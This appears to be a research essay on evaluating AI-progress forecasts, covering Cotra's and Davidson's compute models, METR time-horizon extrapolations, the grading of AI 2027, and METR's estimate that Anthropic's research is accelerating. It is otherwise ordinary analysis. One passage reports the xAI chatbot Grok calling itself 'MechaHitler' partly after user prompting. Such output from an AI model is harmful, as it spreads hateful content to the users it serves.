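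Still, the two fields suggest that an AI forecasting model's fit to history should count for little if the modeller could have chosen parameters to match almost any history, and for more if the modeller stated a narrow range first. The model should also beat a simple benchmark. For exchange rates the benchmark was no change. For AI, a natural one is the steady doubling of METR's time horizon, which a model with 33 parameters ought to beat when forecasting next year's horizon. A critic should also check the parts of the model separately, because two errors can cancel in the past and add up later.

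Lucas's objection is harder to deal with, and some climate scientists make a similar one. They argue that nobody has observed a much warmer world, so past data can't tell us whether a model will work there. Steele and Werndl show that if a model's past behaviour has no connection with its future behaviour, every version of the model makes the same predictions about the past. All the likelihood ratios in the formula then equal 1, and the data can neither tune nor test the forecast. Holding back some of the past data for testing doesn't solve this problem.

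Most AI forecasting models face a mild form of this problem. They use past data to estimate how much progress comes from more computing power and more human researchers, and then forecast a period in which AI does much of the research. As Kwa noted of the simpler METR model, AI automated very little research before 2025, so a model could match the data for every year from 2012 to 2024 while its equation for automated research remained almost untested.

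## Postdiction for compute-based AI forecasts

Past data can test the more ordinary forecasts in these models, such as how fast companies will increase spending or how quickly chips will get cheaper, but they can't yet test how AI will speed up AI research. Biological Anchors is a good model to start with because Cotra published its assumptions about spending and chip prices in 2020, before the boom in AI spending.

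### Cotra's inputs after six years

Cotra expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion by 2025. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares that assumption and others with answers from about 30 "superforecasters" in a 2022 forecasting tournament. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records on short-term questions. The last column of the table uses Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) for the first two rows and the Epoch figure that Astral Codex Ten reports for the third. Most entries are annual growth factors.

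| Input | Cotra, 2020 | Superforecasters, 2022 | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion by 2025, then 1.3 to 1.4 | $35 million by 2024, then 1.09 | 3.5 |
| Computation per dollar | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 since 2023 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.2 to 1.4 | 1.5 | About 3 |

Astral Codex Ten judges that Cotra was close on spending and hardware prices, and so more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. The judgment on prices depends on the years chosen, because performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as companies bought a new generation of chips. The judgment on spending may also change. Cotra expected growth to slow to about 1.4 times a year after 2025, but Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth of compute spending in November 2026 at 4 times a year for Anthropic and 3 times for OpenAI. The gap is large, although those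 figures cover each company's total compute spending rather than one training run.

Cotra's big mistake was underestimating algorithmic progress. She relied mainly on a study of six image-recognition models, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 model had halved every 16 months. Cotra thought progress would be slower on a broad goal than on a narrow benchmark that researchers could target directly, so she lengthened the halving time to between 2 and 3.5 years. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research instead found that progress is slow on easy tasks, where researchers have already found the simple improvements, and much faster at the frontier.

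A halving every 16 months means that algorithmic efficiency grows about 1.7 times a year, so Cotra's estimate would have been too low even without her adjustment. On a logarithmic scale, about two thirds of the error came from the data and one third from the adjustment. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

The superforecasters did worse than Cotra on spending and prices. By 2023, at least one training run had cost more than they forecast for the end of 2024. They did better on algorithms, though their question was only about image recognition. When Hadshar put their answers into Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090, mostly because of the answers on spending and prices. The superforecasters didn't endorse that date, and gave transformative AI, which they defined by explosive economic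 growth, less than a 4% chance by 2070. Still, this is a rare case in which early data favour one of two long-range forecasts over the other, since Cotra was closer on the two inputs that account for most of the gap between 2050 and 2090.

### What the errors did to the date

Astral Codex Ten puts Cotra's assumed growth in effective compute at 3.6 times a year, against an actual 10.7. Since she assumed about 1.3 for algorithms, she must have assumed about 2.8 for computing power, where the actual figure was 3.6. A rough calculation shows how much each error mattered. In 2020 the largest AI system had taken about 10^23 FLOP to train, and the middle of Cotra's range for transformative AI was about 10^12 times higher. At a constant rate of growth:

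| Computing power | Algorithms | Growth per year | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed | Assumed | 3.6 | 22 | 2042 |
| Measured | Assumed | 4.7 | 18 | 2038 |
| Assumed | Measured | 8.4 | 13 | 2033 |
| Measured | Measured | 10.7 | 12 | 2032 |

Cotra's own median was about ten years later than the date in the first row because she expected growth to slow after 2025. Correcting only the assumption about algorithms accounts for nearly all of the difference between the first and last rows.

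Cotra's model also understated the uncertainty in its forecasts. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that it used single values for the halving times of hardware prices and algorithms, when it should have used distributions that change over time. If the range for algorithmic progress had been wide enough to include a threefold improvement per year, the model would have given dates up to 2031 much more than Cotra's 10% chance.

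### The requirement is still almost untested

The forecast date also depends on how much effective compute transformative AI needs, and that part of Cotra's model has had little testing. Her distribution for the requirement spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*.

Past training runs can rule out an estimate of the compute needed for transformative AI only if they used more than that amount. If effective compute has grown by a factor of 10.7 a year since 2020, the largest training runs of 2026 used the equivalent of about 10^29 FLOP at 2020 efficiency. That exceeds Cotra's lowest estimate of 10^28, yet AI has not had effects like the Industrial Revolution's. But Cotra gave that estimate only 5% of the weight, so dropping it hardly changes her forecast. Her other estimates are mostly hundreds to trillions of times higher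 than 10^29. Astral Codex Ten adds that the high and low estimates roughly cancel, and that keeping only the most plausible one would barely change the result. This could mean that averaging worked as Cotra intended, or that she was lucky.

The freedom to choose the compute requirement also makes it hard to say what Cotra's model would have forecast if she had got algorithmic progress right. It might have given a date in the early 2030s, which would have looked startling in 2020. Or she might have doubted such an early date and put more weight on the higher estimates of the requirement. Nothing in the record shows that she worked backwards from a date, but a modeller with this much freedom can do so without noticing.

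### Davidson's model with newer numbers

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model took its slow growth rates from Cotra. Its original dates range from 2040 to 2045, the later date coming from *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*. According to the AI Futures Project, newer data make the median roughly a decade earlier. John Crox did the most detailed rerun in 2025 and got about 2030.

Crox made two changes. First, he raised the assumed growth in effective compute from about 2.5 times a year to about 12 times, based on Epoch's data. This alone moved the forecast date of full automation from 2040 to late 2034. Second, he assumed that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Combined with Davidson's estimate of the distance between partial and full automation, this lowered the requirement for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. This change alone moved the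 date from 2040 to 2032. Together the changes gave late 2028, and an average across faster and slower scenarios gave 2030.

The first change corrects an input, as climate scientists do when they rerun an old projection with the emissions that actually occurred. The correction shows that Davidson's equations don't have to produce a date in the 2040s. Climate scientists can also compare their corrected projections with measured warming. The equivalent output of Davidson's model is the share of tasks that AI can do, which nobody measured from 2020 to 2025.

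The second change is a guess about that share. Crox thought anything from 1% to 10% was reasonable and admitted that the figure is hard to ground in data. The change also suggests that Davidson's original requirement was too high. Davidson thought that AI able to do a fifth of cognitive tasks would take 10^32 FLOP, about a thousand times the rough figure for 2026 above. So even with the right growth rates, his original settings imply that today's AI can do far less than a fifth of cognitive work. Kwa's model for METR assumes that AI could do 25% to 50% of AI research tasks in January 2026. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because AI research involves a lot of coding, which AI does unusually well, and Kwa's range is also an educated guess. But the mismatch is large enough to support a lower requirement.

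The rerun provides little evidence about Davidson's feedback loop, because in Crox's central scenario AI barely speeds up progress until the last year or so before full automation. The data to date have therefore tested the parts Davidson took from Cotra, and a model with no feedback loop would have done about as well.

### A steady trend in time or in compute

Forecasts based on METR's time horizons have a different problem. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) notes that from 2019 to 2025, time horizons grew at a steady rate, and so did the computing power that AI companies used for research and training. A model that treats the horizon as a function of time and one that treats it as a function of computing power will therefore both fit the data.

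Let Y be the time horizon, t the date and X the total computing power. The two models are

time model: log Y = a + bt

compute model: log Y = p + c log X

If computing power has grown steadily, then log X = q + gt. Substituting this into the compute model gives

log Y = (p + cq) + (cg)t

This is a straight line in time, like the first model, and the two lines are identical when cg = b and p + cq = a. Both models then give the same probability to every observation, so the likelihood ratio is 1 however many AI systems METR tests. Holding back some of the data doesn't help, because computing power grew steadily in those years too.

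Whitfill and colleagues give a reason to believe the second model. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A. If each 1% of extra effective compute lengthens the horizon by γ%, then

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

They also assume that algorithms improve through experiments, which use computing power E:

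dA/dt = k × A^(1 − β) × E^λ

As in Kwa's model, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help. Dividing both sides by A shows that algorithms grow at the rate k × E^λ / A^β. This rate is steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which requires λ × (growth of E) = β × (growth of A). Therefore

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

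Whitfill and colleagues calculate that the growth of algorithms approaches this value within months when computing power grows as fast as it has recently. If companies also split their computing power between training and experiments in constant proportions, C and E both grow at the same rate as the total, X, and the result is

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of X

Since Y and X both grew at constant rates, γ must have been constant too. If γ stays constant, halving the growth of computing power halves the growth of time horizons. The estimates are about 0.45 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β, so each 1% of extra computing power lengthens the time horizon by about 0.9%.

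### When the two models part

Whitfill and colleagues compared the two forecasts using OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported in the press in 2025. These projections have computing power growing at roughly its old pace until about 2028 and then slowing. AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2029 on the simple trend and in 2033 in the compute model. At 80% reliability, the compute model reaches the one-month horizon seven years later than the trend does.

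The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the journey takes place after the slowdown. If n doublings remain when growth falls to a fraction s of its old rate, and each doubling used to take D months, then

delay = n × D × (1/s − 1)

If an AI's horizon doubles every seven months and that growth rate is halved, a milestone four doublings away is delayed by 28 months, and one twelve doublings away by 84 months. The delay is longer at 80% reliability than at 50%, because the horizon at 80% is shorter and needs more doublings to reach the same milestone. Delays also grow if extra computing power brings diminishing returns. In a version of the model that allows for this, the one-week horizon at 50% reliability is delayed by seven years instead of two.

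The two models agree about the past but differ greatly in their forecasts, so it matters whether other evidence can separate them. One way to test this is to compare AI systems from the same date that were trained with different amounts of computing power. Whitfill and colleagues did this with two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members used nearly the same algorithms but very different amounts of computing power. They plotted the logarithm of the time horizon, mostly estimated from other benchmarks, against the logarithm of training compute. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently developers balanced model size and training data.

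This is good evidence that more training compute lengthens the horizon. The main reasons for caution are that the comparison covers only two families and that the trend flattens somewhat at the top. Because the comparison holds algorithms fixed, it doesn't show that halving the growth of compute would also halve the pace of algorithmic progress. By the estimates above, nearly half of the growth in time horizons comes from algorithms. If algorithms kept improving at the old pace, halving the growth of compute would cut the growth of horizons by about a quarter instead of a half.

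The main question is therefore what limits algorithmic research. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the only limit is computing power for experiments, which they say rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own algorithms ever faster without more chips. When they add a growing number of human researchers, halving the growth of computing power still cuts horizon growth by about 45%. But the AI Futures Model and Kwa's model also count AI as research labour, which could grow much faster than any human staff. If these models are right, AI labour could offset much of a compute slowdown. All of the models discussed here can fit the data from 2019 to 2025.

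Events so far don't show which is more accurate either, because OpenAI's projected slowdown doesn't begin until about 2028. Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and thinks the trends behind this growth will probably continue through 2030. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, which might be an early sign of a slowdown.

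The recent growth in time horizons is some evidence against the compute model. The AI Futures Project noted in December 2025 that horizons had grown faster since 2024 than before. If horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, compute should have grown faster too, but Epoch's figures show no such change in training compute. Kokotajlo's preferred explanation was that companies had begun to put much more of their computing power into reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error. On this view the gain is temporary, because companies can't keep raising that share once it makes up most of the total. He also considered that the trend might be superexponential. If the first explanation is right, the compute model could be kept by adding a term for how companies use their computing power. But adding a term after seeing the data is tuning, so the better fit would be only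 weak evidence for the model.

### Why automation leaves no trace before 2025

Kwa doubts that anyone can backtest the effect of AI on AI research. Under Kwa's equation, the effect would be small in the data so far. Research output rises by a factor of 1 / (1 − f)^α, where f is the share of research tasks that AI can do and α is about 0.21 in the middle of Kwa's ranges. If AI could do 5% of the tasks, output would be about 1% higher than with no automation. At 37.5%, the middle of Kwa's range for January 2026, it would be about 10% higher, and at 90% about 60% higher.

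Measurements of algorithmic progress are far too imprecise to detect a 10% change. Without the 10% boost, Kwa's growth rate for software efficiency would have been about 4.3 times a year instead of 5. Whitfill and colleagues estimate algorithmic progress at 3.5 times a year, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.9 to 37. That interval excludes Cotra's 1.3 but includes both 4.3 and 5.

The test will get easier as AI does more of the research. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at public prices, had recently been doubling about every month. Spending is a poor measure of how much the agents help, but a modeller who recorded automation and algorithmic progress from 2025 onwards could eventually fit the equation to one part of the record and check it on another. By then the developments being forecast might be close, which would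 leave little time to act on the result.

### Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg

Another kind of postdiction is to check whether earlier forecasters who used a similar method were right. The AI Futures Project thinks forecasting AI from the computing power of the brain has a "surprisingly good track record". Its main examples are Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. In 1999 Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029. Since 2001, Legg has put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50%.

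Neither 2028 nor 2029 has arrived, so these predictions can't yet be checked against outcomes. Calling them good because they resemble some of today's forecasts assumes that the models with early dates are correct, which is the question at issue. Moravec's record is also mixed. He predicted human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, which failed, but in 1988 he also predicted it on personal computers by 2030. His record therefore looks better or worse depending on which date a reader picks.

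Selection is another problem, because people remember the forecasters whose dates now look plausible. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's review, which Sarma and colleagues cite, covers 95 predictions. If 95 forecasters had picked dates at random from a sixty-year span, about eight would have landed in any given five-year window. Two well-known predictions for the late 2020s are therefore weak evidence of skill. Armstrong and Sotala also found that experts and non-experts made similar predictions, which makes it harder to argue that the successful forecasters knew better.

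The AI Futures Project is right to use what other people at the time would probably have said as a benchmark, and a method applied consistently deserves more credit than a lucky guess. Measuring how much more would require collecting every forecast based on the brain's computing power, including the failures, and comparing them with forecasts made by other methods in the same years.

A correct date might not show that the method was sound. Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg asked when computers would perform as many operations per second as a brain. Cotra's model also included the computation needed to train an AI and progress in algorithms, and gave a date about twenty years later than Kurzweil's. Leaving out training makes a forecast too early and leaving out algorithmic progress makes it too late, so the simpler method's errors may partly cancel, as errors did in Mitchell's 1970 climate projection.

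Legg's forecast will be hard to grade even after 2028, because a 50% chance of human-level AI by the end of that year gets a Brier penalty of 0.25 whether or not such AI exists by then. Kurzweil's forecast would be easier to grade if he had attached a probability to it.

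## Near-term predictions that resolve before the main event

AI did so little AI research before 2025 that data from that period can't show how much it speeds up the research. By late 2026 the effect was large enough to measure, and some models had forecast its size in advance. These forecasts are a fairer test than how well a model fits past data, because nobody can tune a model to a measurement that doesn't exist yet.

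### Quantities along the way

Each run of the AI Futures Model gives a date for the Superhuman AI Researcher, along with the time horizon, the uplift and the pace of AI progress for every month before that date. Anyone with the right data can check those monthly figures while the main event is still years away.

Checking a near-term prediction helps forecast the main event only if the two are correlated in the model. Suppose runs with a high uplift in 2026 mostly reach the Superhuman AI Researcher by 2028, and runs with a low uplift mostly reach it after 2030. Measuring the uplift in 2026 then narrows the date considerably. If the date instead depended mainly on a shortage of training data beginning in 2029, the measurement would hardly help.

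There are also many near-term questions but only one main event. Suppose a model that predicts fast AI progress gives a 60% chance that AI reaches some benchmark score this year, and a model that predicts slow progress gives 20%. If AI reaches it, the likelihood ratio is 3 to 1 in favor of the fast model, and three such independent results would give 27 to 1. Results about AI are rarely independent, though. If all three depend only on whether AI progress is fast that year, AI will reach all three scores or none, and three successes still give only 3 to 1.

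### Grading AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario contains dated figures for 2025 and 2026. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), Lifland compared these figures with actual events. He expressed each result as a pace, where 1 means events are on the scenario's schedule and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast.

A rough example of the calculation uses OpenAI's valuation, which was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario's leading company reached $500 billion in June, and OpenAI had reached it by October. Growth that took two months in the scenario took about six in reality, so the real pace was about a third of the scenario's.

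| Quantity | AI 2027 | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% by mid-2025, from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Two versions of the forecast | 1.04 or 0.66 times the forecast pace |

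Across all the quantities combined, progress was about 65% as fast as AI 2027 predicted. In AI 2027, AI goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after April 2025. At 65% of the predicted pace, that becomes 32 to 51 months, so the same period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland also expects growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moves the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

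The result depends on how the grader averages. Lifland grouped the predictions into categories and averaged those, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives a higher result, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. Lifland preferred categories because his main uncertainty is how capable an AI a given amount of computing power will produce. His reason is sensible, but the choice changes the forecast. At 84%, the developments that the scenario places at the start of 2027 would arrive in May 2027 instead of December.

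The time-horizon graph that the AI Futures Project shared in 2025 contained an error. Actual progress on time horizons was 0.66 times as fast as the curve on that graph, but 1.04 times as fast as a corrected curve taken from the model's runs that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027. So AI was either well behind the forecast or slightly ahead of it, depending on whether the forecast is the curve that readers saw or the one the model implied.

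The scenario's makers also graded themselves. They chose the quantities, the weights and the corrected curve, and judged most of the scenario's descriptive passages to be on schedule. Some judgements were difficult. The scenario predicted that 2025 would bring no incidents as extreme as those of the previous two years, except where users had deliberately prompted them. Then xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of what users had asked it, and Lifland left open whether this counted. He also listed clear misses, such as the prediction that a leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, when the real gap was two months at most.

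The forecasters deserve credit for publishing their spreadsheet and preferring the average that made their scenario look worse. But by then Lifland's median for full coding automation was in the early 2030s, so a slow pace also agreed with his opinion at the time. An outside grader who had not published a predicted date would be more convincing.

Lifland and colleagues repeated the exercise in August 2026 and found that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in AI 2027. At that pace, the events the scenario places at the start of 2027 would happen between March and October of that year.

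AI 2027 is a single story with no probabilities attached, so a pace figure can't be turned into a likelihood ratio. The story is the course of events its authors thought most likely, which they expected to be faster than their median, so a pace somewhat below 1 doesn't refute it. The AI Futures Model does give a probability to every possible pace, and it was tested in November 2026.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

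METR staff spent eleven weeks in autumn 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

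According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR based the number on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

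METR also guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Lifland and colleagues inferred from the two estimates that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. The 1.7 fits an 80% share on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74.

The forecasters had published their previous forecasts less than three months earlier. Even Kokotajlo's, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. On this measure, progress was five months ahead of AI 2027, although in the February grading AI's effect on software research was behind schedule.

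Other forecasters had also expected less. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, who models AI progress, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz thought the surprise was a mistake, because Anthropic had put the figure at 1.5 or more six weeks before, in a document about a new model. Kwa (2026) had provided an earlier clue in July, using Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculated that coding agents alone must be making Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, if the code was as good and as concise as before.

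### How much faster researchers would have to work

Doubling overall progress requires a much larger speed-up of the people doing the research. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She now works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Effective compute grows at the rate of training compute, c, plus the rate of software efficiency, s. If AI doubles the overall rate and training compute grows as before, software must grow at a rate of 2(c + s) − c, which means

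required speed-up of software progress = 2 + c/s

Cotra puts this at 2.5 to 3. Kwa's growth rates for January 2026 give 2.6.

Software progress needs both researchers and computing power for experiments. In a Cobb-Douglas model that weights the two equally, doubling research output with the same computing power takes four times as much labour. To allow for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times for software progress, which takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. She then raises this to about 10 times, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. Informal polls of Anthropic's staff in October 2026 gave a similar figure of 12 times.

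This reasoning can also test Kwa's simpler model from February. An overall speed-up of 1.7 requires software to improve about 2.1 times as fast. With the middle value for the exponent on labour, research output rises 2.1 times only if labour rises about 35 times, which in that model means AI can do about 97% of research tasks. Even with the highest exponent in Kwa's ranges, AI would have to be able to do 88% of them. Kwa had assumed 25% to 50% for January 2026, and the model's median date for reaching 99% was in 2032.

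By this rough calculation, METR's estimate also fits Kwa's model badly. Either labour matters more than Kwa assumed, or computing power for experiments has grown unusually fast, or METR's estimate is too high.

### Keeping the simulations that match

Lifland and colleagues didn't discard their model after the surprise. They kept its equations and parameter distributions, and filtered its simulations in three steps:

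1. Draw the parameters at random many times and run the model for each draw.
2. Discard every run in which AI's speed-up of progress in November 2026 doesn't match METR's estimate.
3. Take the forecast from the runs that remain.

Filtering out runs that don't match a measurement is a crude version of Bayes' rule. A full calculation would multiply each run's weight by the probability of the measurement if that run were true. Filtering sets that probability to 1 for runs that match and 0 for the rest.

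Among the runs that matched a speed-up of 1.7 times in November 2026, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027, only three months later. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the median date moved later. Most runs that reach 1.7 in November were below 1.2 in May, so they are growing faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 would suggest.

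They compared the result with several simple extrapolations:

| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Filtered model, 1.7 times in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent trend in research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in uplift for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research that AI carries out | Late 2027 |
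| Trend in the uplift that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |

All the team's forecasters concluded that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI development. In August, Kokotajlo, who predicted the earliest dates on the team, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

Filtering is weak here because less than 4% of Kokotajlo's runs match, so the new forecast depends on the most extreme futures in the model. Those runs are a good guide only if real progress is fast for the same reason that it is fast in the runs. If the cause is something the model leaves out, the runs have the right speed in November 2026 but may have the wrong speed in 2027.

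In the median surviving run, AI has the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. Testers could check this by comparing how well AI systems from that month and human researchers choose experiments. If the AI systems turned out to be much worse, the filter would have picked runs that match by accident.

### A likelihood ratio, weakened for measurement error

Suppose we use the November result to compare the AI Futures Model with the April 2025 model behind AI 2027. Kokotajlo's version of the newer model gave at most a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more. Nobody has published the corresponding probability for the older model, so we assume it was 20%. If the speed-up is real, the likelihood ratio is 5 to 1 in favor of the older model. Someone who previously thought the two equally credible should now put 83% on the older one, and someone who thought the newer model four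 times as credible should now slightly prefer the older one.

But nobody observed the speed-up directly. The observation is that METR *reported* one, and METR could be wrong. Suppose that METR would report a figure this high 70% of the time if the speed-up were real. Call the chance that it would report the same figure if the real speed-up were much smaller the false-alarm rate, e. Then for a model that gave probability p to a real speed-up,

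P(report | model) = 0.7p + e(1 − p)

| False-alarm rate | Newer model, p = 4% | Older model, p = 20% | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the speed-up is real, on the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 14% | 5 to 1 | 100% |
| 1% | 3.8% | 14.8% | 3.9 to 1 | 74% |
| 5% | 7.6% | 18% | 2.4 to 1 | 37% |
| 20% | 22% | 30% | 1.4 to 1 | 13% |

The false-alarm rate matters so much because a real speed-up was unlikely under the newer model. When an event is rare, even a small chance of a mistaken report can exceed the chance of the event itself.

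The last column also matters for the filtering, because discarding every run that doesn't match treats the report as certainly right, as in the first row. Someone who trusted Kokotajlo's August distribution and thought the false-alarm rate was 5% should give 37% of the weight to the matching runs and the other 63% to runs with a smaller speed-up, most of which give later dates.

METR's published ranges are too wide to support a false-alarm rate near zero. METR would not find a total acceleration of 1.3 times surprising, and if AI caused 80% of it, the speed-up from AI would be about 1.2 times, as Greenblatt expected. With the same 80% share, the all-developer figure of 1.4 gives a speed-up of about 1.3. If the total is 2 but AI caused only half of it, the speed-up is 1.4.

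Benchmark scores can also rise faster for reasons unrelated to automated research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to past data on four measures of AI ability and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch credits to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR's judgement that AI caused most of the later acceleration at Anthropic depends on ruling out this kind of cause.

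Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, gives the most detailed case for a smaller effect. Tadepalli largely confirmed METR's findings in an earlier explainer but later came to doubt them. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the main cause, but not faster growth in compute for *experiments*. In Greenblatt's model, doubling the usual growth rate of experiment compute makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, with no extra help from AI. On a logarithmic scale, that would explain about 31% of a doubling, more than the 20% that METR attributes to everything except AI.

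Tadepalli expects experiment compute to have grown this way because a company has good reason to give more computing power to researchers who become more productive. The extra computing power would then be partly a result of AI's help, which makes the cause harder to identify. For forecasting, the distinction matters mainly if Anthropic can't keep raising its spending on experiments at that rate.

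Tadepalli also doubts the staff polls. In Greenblatt's model, researchers must work about seven times faster to produce a speed-up of 1.6. By Tadepalli's calculation, a company in that position would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, than give up its AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of headcount or 30% of compute to keep the newest AI rather than return to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this into an uplift of about 1.3 and an overall speed-up of 1.10 to 1.12.

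The OpenAI answers probably understate the total effect, because GPT-5.2, from December 2025, was already useful for research. They also come from a different company, and Tadepalli thinks the true effect at Anthropic is higher. Still, asking researchers about the same thing in two ways has given answers of 12 and 1.3, so neither answer is precise enough to support a false-alarm rate of 1%.

A false-alarm rate between 5% and 20% seems reasonable to someone who can see only the public evidence, and rates in that range favor the older model by a factor of about 1.4 to 2.4. METR's staff saw the redacted evidence and may be right to use a lower rate. The result also depends on the 20% assumed for the older model. If that were 10%, the factor at a 5% false-alarm rate would be only about 1.5.

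### Was the older model right or lucky?

The December 2025 revision reduced an effect that METR later found to be large, and eleven months after the revision the evidence pointed towards the unrevised forecast.

This doesn't make the corrections wrong, because they removed a bug, which can't be evidence about AI, and an unnoticed assumption that software never gets harder to improve.

AI 2027's timing also isn't what we would expect from a model with the right mechanism. In February 2026, Lifland estimated that AI's effect on software research at the end of 2025 was only about as large as AI 2027 had assumed for its starting point in early 2025. The scenario then had the effect reaching 1.9 times for software by the end of 2026, while METR's estimate implies about 2.1 by the formula above. The real effect seems to have stayed small and then risen steeply, so AI 2027 was too high for a year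 and then slightly too low, and its values happened to be similar to the real ones in late 2026.

Most likely, both models lack something that made the effect grow quickly in 2026, and the older model's errors had been making up for it. When the AI Futures Project removed those errors, which had made its forecast too fast, the remaining error made it too slow. Two mistakes cancelled in the same way in the 1970 climate projection. After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault by changing both the parameters and the equations, but they reached no strong conclusion and call the analysis highly preliminary.

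The data may yet support part of the older model. If Anthropic really has made two years of progress in one, it has also used up ideas twice as fast, and its progress should begin to slow if software research gets harder quickly. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If that is still true in late 2027, modellers should give more weight to values near zero for β, which measures how quickly software progress gets harder. This would be a better reason to return to the older assumption than a single match in November 2026.

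Only a year earlier, near-term evidence had pointed the other way. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) described an argument for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by then. That hadn't happened. Horizons were doubling about every 135 days, which Greenblatt considered only somewhat faster than the historical rate of 210 days. The project's own February grading also favoured slower models. Anyone who ranked the models by their latest results would have changed their ranking twice in fifteen months.

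### Short-run accuracy as a guide to the long run

Ranking models by near-term results makes sense only if forecasters who do well over one year also tend to do well over ten. The most direct evidence on AI comes from a survey that Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, describe. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people forecast several measures of AI progress for the end of 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the results:

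| Measure | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is an expert's solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

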